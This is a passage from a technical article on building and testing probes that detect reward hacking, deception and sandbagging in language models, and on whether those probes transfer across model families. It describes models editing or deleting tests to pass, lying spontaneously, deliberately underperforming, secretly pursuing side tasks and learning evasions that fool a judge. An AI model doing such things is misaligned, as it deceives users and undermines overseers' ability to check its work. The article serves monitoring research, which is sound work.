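Trott describes the experiment as a lower bound because these models share a design and training data, and findings that don't carry over between them are unlikely to carry over anywhere. The experiment measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output, so it doesn't test the functional axis. Trott considers function the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. On that view, reward-hacking directions at different depths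 in Llama and Qwen could still be the same signature, and matching depths would be additional evidence.

### Claims in order of strength

Researchers can make at least five claims about a shared signature. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim does not always imply all the weaker ones.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Implies | Does not imply |
|---|---|---|---|
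| The recipe works when refitted | Labeled examples from each model, some held out for testing | – | – |
| It works at the same relative depth | Refitted detectors at many layers, with the best ones at similar depths | Refitting works | – |
| The direction carries over through a learned map | A map fitted without hacking labels, then a test on labeled examples from the second model | Refitting should work, given enough examples | Same depth |
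| Intervening changes behavior in the same way | Steering or ablation in each model, with control directions | The direction affects the behavior in both | Good detection, same depth or a working map |
| A frozen detector works | Direction and threshold fixed before anyone examines the second model's hacks | Refitting should work; so does the map, if a map carried the detector over | Same depth or same effect of intervening |

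A detector refitted in each model shows that hacked and honest answers differ detectably in each, but not that they differ in the same way. Llama's detector might respond to the text of a rewritten test while Qwen's responds to something closer to an intention to cheat, and both could reach an AUROC of 0.95. An easy check would be to feed the same answers to both models and compare the detectors' scores. If the detectors track the same thing, they should tend to make the same mistakes.

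Some general evidence supports comparing layers by relative depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, examined which texts have similar activations in 24 open models. These nearest-neighbor relationships changed from layer to layer within a model but were approximately the same at corresponding layers of different models. A claim that a signature occurs at a particular depth also requires evidence that the detector does worse at other depths. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* used a layer about 44% of the way through Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and that layer's average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's in each. That makes 44% a good choice, but if many layers do almost as well, it is weak evidence that the signature is specific to that depth.

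**Learned maps.** Although two models have different axes, a researcher can estimate how to translate between them by running the same ordinary text through both. The usual map is affine, meaning a matrix $M$ plus a constant vector $b$:

$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}$$

A steering vector is a change in the activations, so it goes from model A to model B through $M_{A\to B}$. A probe is a scoring rule, and it needs the map in the other direction. To score an answer from B, one translates its activations back to A and applies A's probe there:

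$$w_A \cdot (M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^{\top} w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

The vector $M_{B\to A}^{\top} w_A$ is therefore A's probe in B's terms.

Several studies have used such maps within a family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied through a map to Pythia-160M was about as accurate as one trained directly on Pythia-160M. They also transferred steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2 to change the language of the reply. This worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, using a map fitted on the vectors that turn final activations into token probabilities.

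*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* gives the most direct evidence on maps between families. The researchers fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text, without labels for the concepts they later tested, truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% scores about 0.90. Transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own vector, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers set in advance.

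Some of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance in activations on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on texts about the tested concepts. A map fitted on Wikipedia might do even worse on programs that cheat. The reward-hacking comparisons between Llama, Qwen, Falcon and Phi all used refitted detectors, so they don't show whether a hacking direction would still work when mapped from one model to another.

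**Interventions.** Comparing interventions requires a common scale, because a push of the same size can be mild in one model and destructive in another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured how much each push changed next-word predictions on unrelated sentences, then compared directions within a model using pushes that changed those predictions equally. Gemma's activations are so much larger that its pushes had to be ten times smaller relative to activation length.

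As in Bajwa and Poesio's comparison, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference of means. But the difference of means was worse at detection, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89 across the two concepts, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes. If ablating a hacking probe's direction reduces hacking in Llama but not in Qwen, the two models may still share a signature, because the Qwen probe may have found a direction that detects hacking but has little effect on it.

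**Frozen detectors.** Nobody can copy a detector from Llama to Qwen unchanged, because the models' axes differ. The closest equivalent is to fit a map between the models on ordinary text, then fix the direction and the threshold before examining any hacks from Qwen. This is much harder than getting a good AUROC because the threshold also has to work in the new model. Suppose the four toy answers all scored 2 points higher in the new model, with the hacked answers at 12 and 20 and the honest ones at 2 and 10. The AUROC would still be 1, but the old threshold of 9 would flag the honest answer that scored 10. This kind of shift occurs if the map gives a bad estimate of the constant in the probe equation.

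A frozen detector that passes is strong evidence for monitoring but, like any probe, says little about what causes the hacking.

### When one behavior has several valid explanations

The claims so far concern detectors and interventions. Some researchers want to make the stronger claim that two models hack by the same mechanism. This is hard to establish, partly because even one model's behavior can have many valid mechanistic explanations, a problem known as non-identifiability.

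Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search almost exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Different algorithms can compute XOR, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

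The researchers searched the network for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85, and each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To test each match, they changed a step in the algorithm and its counterpart in the network, then checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks had more explanations, while training on more tasks reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

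XOR is far simpler than anything a language model does, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Both circuits solved the task perfectly but shared only 96 of their combined 2,351 connections, or 4.1%.

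When a model's behavior has several valid explanations, comparisons between models can go wrong in two opposite ways. A researcher might find different circuits in Llama and Qwen only because the search happened to pick a different valid explanation in each. Or the researcher might test for one proposed mechanism and find it in both models only because many different mechanisms would fit each network.

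In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined when a difference in circuit structure reflects a difference in mechanism. They used a task in which a model must copy a word from earlier in a sequence, and varied only how common the words were in the training data. An automated method removed connections that had little effect on the output and kept the rest as the circuit. Three runs for each combination of five Pythia models and five sets of words produced 75 circuits.

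Circuits for rare and common words differed in structure but did the same thing. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different frequency groups had an average overlap of 0.37 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit). But when the researchers added connections that appeared for only one group of words to a shared core, accuracy on the other groups rose 81 to 97% as much as on the original group. In the four larger models, they also replaced internal activations for one group with those from another, and the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time.

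To check that their analysis could also detect different mechanisms, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying a token from the prompt or looking up the answer in a memorized table. In six networks, they confirmed by direct ablation that the rules used different components. The analysis then found an overlap of 0.21 between circuits for different rules, compared with 0.79 between runs for the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

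A structural difference between two models doesn't rule out that they share a function, though it does count against a claim that they use the same components in the same arrangement. A real difference is better shown by circuits that can't substitute for each other. Substitution has to be tested case by case, since some collections of circuits for a single task have turned out not to be interchangeable. Between families, it also requires a map from one model's internal representations to the other's, and a poor map can also make substitution fail. If a truthfulness direction transfers between two models through a given map and a hacking direction does not, a real difference in the hacking signature becomes more likely.

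Different families sometimes appear to solve a task differently. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test that doesn't require describing the mechanism. They create variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether one model's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. A score of 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this comparison. On the same gift-giving task, scores averaged 0.73 among Pythia models and 0.92 among GPT-2 models, but only 0.13 between the families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also reports that models of about 1 billion parameters reach the same capability through different mechanisms, and compares this to vision, which vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods achieve with different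 proteins.

How much a shared mechanism matters depends on the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that one could require only that an explanation predict or control behavior. A monitor can work in two families that hack by different mechanisms, as long as both mechanisms leave a trace it can detect. Someone who wants to remove hacking by changing a particular component has more reason to care whether the mechanism is the same.

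### Repeating, varying and extending an analysis

Researchers also use "the result holds up" to mean several things. Terms vary between fields, but these distinctions are useful here. A result is reproducible if repeating the same analysis on the same data gives it again. It is robust if other defensible analyses of the same data lead to the same conclusion. It replicates if the same analysis gives it again on new data of the same kind, such as fresh answers from the same model. It generalizes if it also holds in a different kind of case, such as another model family or task.

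A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the copying experiment shows. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested replication by drawing fresh words for each of their three runs. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same group of words, so the exact circuit did not replicate. Its performance did replicate, since circuits were about as accurate on the words from another run as on their own.

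To check robustness, the researchers changed the cut-off for removing connections. This made the circuits two to three times larger or smaller, but changed how well the group-specific connections transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points. Another finding depended on how the researchers switched connections off, even though it was statistically significant in all five models. The group-specific connections had a small advantage on their own group of words, but it disappeared when the researchers set connections to zero instead of substituting values from another prompt.

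The researchers then repeated the main analyses on a grammar task, choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject of a sentence. As in the copying task, circuits differed in structure and transferred broadly. Another pattern did not generalize. In the copying task, circuits for rare words worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones, but in the grammar task the direction flipped in four of the five models. All of the models were Pythia, so the study did not test whether the findings hold in other families.

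The reward-hacking comparisons have the opposite gap. Wilhelm and colleagues covered three families but used one main set of choices for the layers, tokens and threshold. Testing whether the result is robust to those choices could begin with the activations of any one of the three models and doesn't require a fourth family.

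## Choosing the examples, the layer and the tokens

Anyone who builds a probe has to decide what counts as a hack, where to find examples, and which layer and tokens to read. Several options are usually defensible, and they can give different results. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls such decisions "researcher degrees of freedom", and its examples include whether to collect more data, which observations to exclude and which measures to combine. Researchers rarely settle all such decisions in advance, and they often try several analyses and report the one that worked.

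Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect, where a single test should find a false one 5% of the time. Choosing among two outcome measures and their average raised the rate to 9.5%. On its own, adding participants when the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%, choosing whether to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and choosing whether to drop one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who did all four found a false effect 60.7% of the time. The team also ran a real experiment in which undisclosed flexibility let them "show" that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students nearly a year and a half younger.

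None of this requires dishonesty. The same team found that roughly 30 psychology articles used cut-offs ranging from 100 to 300 milliseconds for a response too fast to count, and any of these values is easy to justify. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 such decisions. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024) describes the same problem in biomedical research, where neither theory nor practical guidance usually singles out a best analysis. Probe studies seldom depend on a significance test, but an analyst who tries many probes and reports the highest AUROC runs the same kind of risk.

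### The choices behind one score

The table lists choices that an analyst makes before computing any score, with options from the reward-hacking studies and from research on deception.

| Choice | Some options |
|---|---|
| What counts as a hack | Any attempted shortcut, or only a successful one (both in *hacktrace*); any text from a hack adapter (Wilhelm and colleagues) |
| Source of examples | Contrasting sentences or prompts; hacks that a prompt permits; hacks that a model learned in training |
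| Who wrote the text | The studied model (on-policy), or a person or another model (off-policy) |
| Layer | A fixed depth; the best layer on validation data (Meek and colleagues); an average over layers (Wilhelm and colleagues) |
| Tokens and pooling | The last token of the prompt (Beigi and colleagues); the average over the answer (Wilhelm and colleagues); the eight highest-scoring tokens (*hacktrace*) |
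| Features | Raw activations; sparse-autoencoder features |
| Classifier | Difference of means; logistic regression; a small neural network |

An analyst who considers three sources of examples, four layers, five ways of combining tokens, three kinds of features (raw, standardized or from a sparse autoencoder) and three classifiers has 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 540 possible probes. Allowing two definitions of a hack doubles the number to 1,080. A paper that reports one AUROC has usually reported the result for one of these probes. Running all of them is called a multiverse analysis.

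Most measurements of how much these choices matter come from probes for deception. The methods for reward hacking are largely the same, so these measurements are evidence by analogy, but the sizes of the effects may differ.

### Who decides what a hack is

*hacktrace* compared two definitions of a positive example. Under the first, an answer is positive if its final code or tests contain a shortcut, such as an edited test or a hard-coded output. Under the second, the program must also pass the visible tests but fail a hidden set. If a model deletes one failing test but still fails another visible one, the answer is positive under the first definition and negative under the second. A probe trained on the second definition therefore learns to give low scores to failed cheating. Training on the first definition, which includes failed attempts, substantially improved detection.

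The choice of which answers to judge also affected the number of positives. At first the researchers sent a language model judge only the answers that passed the visible tests or changed them. An audit then found failed attempts among the rest, such as emptied test files, and judging those groups in full added 8,413 positives, about a quarter of the final total. By comparison, the judges rarely disagreed about individual answers, with a second model giving the same verdict as the first on 95.9% of those it checked.

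Agreement is sometimes lower. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) used a lie detector to decide which answers should get expensive checking during training. It had GPT-4o label 200 answers from Llama-3.1-8B with two different prompts. With a prompt that allowed only "deceptive" or "truthful", GPT-4o marked 23.5% of the answers as deceptive. With a stricter prompt, which had a third category for ambiguous answers and counted attempts to mislead by omission, it marked 30.0%.

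After training that pressured the model to deceive, the two figures were 57.5% and 74.0%. A human annotator who could not see the judge's labels agreed with the stricter prompt in 28 of the 33 disagreements about the trained model, but in only 15 of 27 about the original one. The trained model had learned evasions that the simpler prompt tended to miss. A labeling rule that works before training can therefore become less accurate afterward, when researchers look for reward hacking.

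### Contrasting prompts

A common way to build deception probes requires no examples of real deception. The analyst gives the model the same factual sentence twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after one to pretend to be deceptive. The analyst then trains a logistic regression on the activations to distinguish the two cases. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 probes this way for Gemma 2 9B, varying four choices, and repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in AUROC came from each choice.

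| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual sentences | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

The wording clearly matters most here in both families, but variance exaggerates the contrast because it is measured in squared units. In terms of standard deviation, a typical change of layer in Gemma moved the AUROC about a fifth as much as a typical change of wording.

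The shares also depend on which options the researchers tried. They wrote dozens of prompt pairs but tried only three of Gemma's 42 layers (20, 25 and 31), all in the middle or later part of the model. Including an early layer could have raised the share for layers. Seven of the prompt pairs were controls for harmless behavior such as joking, and if any of these were in the experiment, they would have raised the share for wording. The result is good evidence that wording matters, but not that layers can be ignored.

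The choice of prompt pair can have a large effect on a probe's score on a particular test. MASK is a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie, for example by having them speak for a company with something to hide. On one part of MASK, a probe built from the default pair had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than chance. A probe built from a pair about lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697.

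### Instructed and spontaneous behavior

Examples of bad behavior are much easier to collect by asking the model for them. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on two Llama models whether a probe built on such examples also detects unrequested behavior. Their detector was a logistic regression on the middle layer at the last token of the answer. Its overall AUROC was 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. They then separated lies that followed an instruction to deceive from spontaneous ones, and compared each lie with a truthful answer to the same question.

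For instructed lies, the AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, it was 0.61 in the 8B model and 0.72 in the 70B model when the researchers trained the detector on the model's own answers. Those figures fell to 0.54 and 0.53 when they trained it on text from elsewhere. At its working threshold, the detector caught only 9% of the 8B model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the 70B model's. This failure did not show up in the overall figures because spontaneous lies made up only 271 of the 8B model's 2,979 lies and 122 of the 70B model's 2,928.

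The researchers do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of the missed lies were subtle, and several revealed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. One "deceptive" answer reported the smuggled explosives in nearly the same words as the truthful one. Some of the failure may therefore come from the labels.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found a smaller gap in Llama 3.1 70B, using scenarios that gave the model an incentive to deceive.

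| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

A probe trained on spontaneous deception performed almost as well on instructed deception, but a probe trained on instructed deception transferred less well to spontaneous deception. The 0.918 comes from the best arrangement of tokens that Luikham tried. The gap was much wider for probes that also had to identify the type of lie. Those trained on instructed examples recognized 16% of spontaneous fabrications, compared with 93% for those trained on spontaneous examples.

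Both studies suggest that testing on instructed examples overstates how well detectors work, though they differ on how much. The available result for reward hacking is closer to Luikham's. *hacktrace* collected its examples with prompts that permit shortcuts, including an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". The detectors still reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 1.00 on answers produced without this permission. Shortcuts in code may be easier to recognize than lies of omission, because an edited test is visible in the text with or without such a prompt.

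### Whose text the model reads

Training a probe on text that another model wrote lets an analyst use the same examples for every model in the study, but the probe can then raise many false alarms on text the studied model generates. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on short answers from an existing dataset and applied it to longer answers that Llama 8B had generated. With the threshold set to catch nearly every lie, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Detectors trained on the model's own answers raised fewer false alarms on such answers.

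Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Telling FIBS*, using far more varied data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, almost none written by the models they studied. They then tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, where an agent does a task for a user while secretly pursuing another. The best probe on Qwen3.5-397B reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the agent's own actions. Performance was still rising at about 153,000 training examples, so probes trained on off-policy text may do poorly partly because the datasets are small and uniform.

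A change of training data can also affect one family more than another. In the lie-detector oversight study, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK and applied them to their main dataset. The detectors worked reasonably well in Llama models, but in Qwen models a threshold that caught 90% of lies also flagged more than 30% of truthful answers. Someone who trained only on MASK could conclude that the signature is specific to Llama, when the MASK examples may just be poorly suited to Qwen.

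### Tokens, features and classifiers

Token choice explained less than 1% of the variance in the experiment by Natarajan and colleagues, probably in part because their training sentences were short and several of the token windows overlapped. Other experiments found much larger effects. When Luikham trained and tested probes on spontaneous deception, those that read the answer had an AUROC of 0.981, while those that read the last token of the prompt had 0.604.

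The choice of token also changed how similar the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were. For fabrication, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 when Luikham computed them from the answers, but only 0.052 when he used the last token of the prompt. Yet directions from the last prompt token worked best for steering, so it is not obvious which position an analyst should use to get one direction for both detection and steering.

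Another experiment compared two ways of pooling tokens. The experimenter trained probes on role-playing dialogue and applied them to sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers test questions badly. In exploratory work on Llama-3.1-8B, averaging the last four tokens of an answer gave different results from averaging all of them. The experimenter then set the rule for the comparison before running it on Llama-3.2-3B, with 912 answers in their original form and again with each reduced to a standard sentence stating the chosen option.

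| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

On the original answers, the choice of tokens decides whether the probe does better or worse than chance. Rewriting the answers raised the AUROC under one token rule and lowered it under the other. The two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448), so chance variation among the answers probably doesn't explain the difference. The fixed sentence removed both the model's reasoning and its formatting, so the cause is hard to identify. The held-out model was another Llama, so the experiment shows that the effect carries over within a family.

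A pooling rule can also favor one family over another, because the hacking score peaked at different points in the reasoning of the Llama and Qwen models that Wilhelm and colleagues studied.

Some analysts add a follow-up question, such as whether the model did anything the user did not ask for, and read the activations as the model answers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the wording of this question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters. An analyst who compares model sizes using a single wording could therefore conclude that the small model lacks the signature when the question was just badly chosen.

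The choice between raw activations and sparse-autoencoder features seems to matter less. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared the two in Gemma 2 27B on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that open models told in different situations. Averaged over seven kinds of probe, the AUROCs differed by at most 0.04 on each dataset.

Classifiers varied more. In one of their tests on Mistral Small 3.1 24B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.84 and the difference of means had 0.44 on the same activations. A more flexible classifier that included products of activations reached only 0.67. In *Telling FIBS*, four kinds of probe usually came within 0.05 of each other on the larger models, but on Kimi K3 they ranged from 0.89 to 0.98. An analyst can't know in advance whether the probes will differ this much on a new model.

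### Which layer to read

Layers in different models can be compared by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 24 is two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, but three-quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. Qwen's layer 24 therefore corresponds to about layer 21 in Llama. Wolfram and Schein found that similar depths tend to hold similar information, but this doesn't show which depth is best for a given behavior.

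Moustafa and colleagues expected a layer 66% of the way through the model to work better than one at 20%, but the results for logistic regression on Mistral were mixed.

| Dataset | The lie | AUROC at 20% depth | AUROC at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model follows an instruction to misdescribe itself, for example as human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Gender Secret | It denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
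| Harm-Pressure Choice | It picks an answer it believes is wrong on a hazardous topic | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | It denies knowing how to do something dangerous | 0.14 | 0.13 |

On Gender Secret, the probe does worse than chance at the early layer and slightly better than chance at the later one. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the order is reversed. Reading only the early layer would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion about each dataset from reading only the later one. The comparison covers only two layers, and the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance.

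They explain the third row by suggesting that later layers may lose some of the surface features that mark these lies. This is doubtful, because when they trained a fresh probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half, the later layer did at least as well on all four. The comparison is not exact, since these fresh probes read activations after a follow-up question. Still, the later layer seems to contain the information needed to detect these lies, and the probe trained on other kinds of lies may have learned the wrong direction for them.

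One way to choose the layer is to fix it beforehand, as the lie-detector oversight study did with the middle layer. This avoids searching across layers but may miss the signal.

Another way to choose the layer is to use validation data, meaning labeled examples set aside for such decisions. Meek and colleagues chose layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B because it best separated passages where the model hacks from passages where it declines to. They could instead have compared hacking passages with all other passages, so this method also requires choosing a validation task.

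A third approach is to average over layers. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues used six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of a model's depth. They trained their simpler probes separately on each layer and averaged the scores, leaving out layers where training had gone poorly. *hacktrace* used 22 layers, two sets of tokens and two ways of pooling them, which made 88 probes. The researchers used cross-validation to choose how many to keep, and kept all 88. Averaging protects against an unlucky choice of layer and works across models of different depth. But it can make results worse on a dataset like Harm-Pressure Choice, where it would combine a layer that tends to rank lies above truthful answers with one that does the opposite.

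### The best of 32 layers

Choosing the layer with the highest AUROC and then reporting that AUROC makes a probe look better than it is. The size of the bias is easy to work out for a useless probe, whose true AUROC is 0.5. With $n_1$ hacked and $n_0$ honest responses, the standard error of its measured AUROC (the typical distance from 0.5 due to chance) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

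With 50 responses of each kind, the standard deviation of a useless probe's AUROC is $\sqrt{101/30{,}000}$, or about 0.058, so a single useless probe will usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Now suppose that the model has 32 layers, with a useless probe on each, and that their errors are independent. The largest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.07 standard errors above the mean, so the best layer's expected AUROC is

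$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.058 \approx 0.62$$

The chance that at least one layer scores above 0.6 is about three in four. If an analyst searched all 540 combinations from the earlier count, and the combinations' errors were also independent, the best score would average about 0.68.

Real layers are not independent. Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so neighboring layers hold much of the same information, and every probe is scored on the same 100 responses. If one layer's probe happens to rank the hacked responses too high, the next layer's probably does too. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two layers, and for simplicity assume it is the same for every pair. The part of the error that all layers share raises or lowers them together and averages out to zero, so only the remainder can make one layer win. The expected best AUROC becomes

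$$0.5 + 2.07 \times 0.058 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

This is about 0.55 when the correlation is 0.8. It is 0.5 when the correlation is 1, because the 32 probes are then identical and choosing among them makes no difference.

More data also reduces the inflation from selecting the best layer. With 500 responses of each kind, the best of 32 independent, uninformative layers would have an average AUROC of only about 0.54. The size of the smaller group matters most. In the Falcon WebShop result, a useless predictor's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.13, because only five of the 781 steps were bad purchases. Layer selection alone could hardly produce an AUROC of 0.95 from 50 examples of each kind, but it could account for many figures around 0.6.

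Nested selection removes this bias by choosing the layer and measuring its performance on different responses:

1. Divide the labeled responses into five parts and set one aside.
2. Using only the other four parts, train a probe on each layer and choose the best layer by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some responses and tests on the rest.
3. Train the probe for that layer on all four parts and score it on the part set aside.
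4. Repeat with each of the other parts set aside in turn, and average the five AUROCs.

The responses in the last part did not influence the choice of layer, so a useless probe averages 0.5 on them however many layers the analyst tried. The procedure may choose a different layer each time, and reporting the chosen layers shows how strongly the data favor any one of them. Any other choice the analyst makes by looking at results, such as the tokens or the classifier, also has to be made inside step 2. The parts should contain different programming problems, as in *hacktrace*, because otherwise a probe can score well by recognizing a problem on which the model often cheats.

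A simpler check is to test whether the prompt pair that scores best on one half of the data also scores best on the other half. Natarajan and colleagues split each test dataset this way, chose the best of 16 prompt pairs on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen pair came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice partly reflected real differences between the pairs. They chose and measured on the same data to get their headline gain of 0.108 in average AUROC from matching the prompt to the dataset, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

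Nested selection corrects the score only for new responses of the same kind. A researcher can test whether a choice of layer carries over to another family by selecting the relative depth in Llama, then fitting and testing the probe at the same relative depth in Qwen.

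## Choosing the score, the threshold and the comparison

A finished probe gives every answer a score. The analyst still has to choose a metric to summarize the scores, a threshold for raising alarms, and something to compare the result with. The same probe can pass or fail depending on these choices.

### Recall when false alarms must be rare

AUROC summarizes performance over all thresholds, but a working monitor uses only one, which usually has to be strict because hacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are hacks. A monitor that flags 5% of honest answers raises 4,995 false alarms. At 1% it raises 999, which is still about ten for every hack. Researchers therefore often report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold to flag a chosen share of honest answers, such as 1%, and measure the share of hacks that score above it.

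Detectors with the same AUROC can differ enormously on this measure, as three made-up examples show.

| Detector | How the scores fall | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% of honest answers outscore every hack; the rest score below every hack | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| B | Honest and hacked scores follow bell curves of equal width | 0.95 | 50% | 75% |
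| C | 90% of hacks outscore every honest answer; the rest look just like honest answers | 0.95 | 90% | 91% |

For detector B, the AUROC depends only on the distance $d$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. An AUROC of 0.95 requires a $d$ of 2.33. The threshold that flags 1% of honest answers is also 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which is the average score of the hacks, so it catches half of them.

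A real probe came fairly close to the extreme case of Detector A. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and used a language model to judge whether the agents' reports to the user were deceptive. They fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on its activations. On runs by Gemini, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%.

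Zhang and colleagues counted recall per run but false positives per turn, so their 5% false-positive rate can understate how many honest runs would be flagged. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 5% rate per turn would produce at least one in 56% of honest 16-turn runs, and a 1% rate would produce at least one in 15%. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, so the true figures may be lower, but they can't be calculated from the per-turn rate alone.

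Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. It is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector correctly leaves alone:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

At the 1% threshold, detectors A, B and C have balanced accuracies of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.95. A detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.50, however common hacks are. But a detector that flags everything gets a high F1 score when hacks are common.

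Researchers use "calibration" in two senses. Calibrating a threshold means choosing it on reference data to give a target false-positive rate. A calibrated score works as a probability, so about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are hacks. A probe can rank answers well without being calibrated in this second sense. For example, Qwen's control adapter had an average score close to 0.5 in Wilhelm and Kao's household game but almost never used an exploit.

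### Moving a threshold to another model

The toy answers with shifted scores showed that a frozen threshold can fail in a new model even when AUROC is unchanged. A larger shift can make the monitor useless. Suppose an analyst freezes detector B, with its threshold of 2.33, and applies it to two more models. Every score is five units higher in one model and five units lower in the other.

| | Original model | Scores 5 higher | Scores 5 lower |
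|---|---|---|---|
| Average honest score | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Average hacked score | 2.33 | 7.33 | −2.67 |
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Hacks flagged | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A paper that reported only AUROC would describe this as perfect transfer.

The analyst could repair the threshold without any labeled hacks by running the new model on ordinary requests, where hacks should be rare, and moving the threshold to the 99th percentile of those scores. The threshold would then come from the new model while the direction stayed frozen, and the analyst should report this. The repair also assumes that honest answers to ordinary requests score about the same as honest answers in the setting where the monitor will run.

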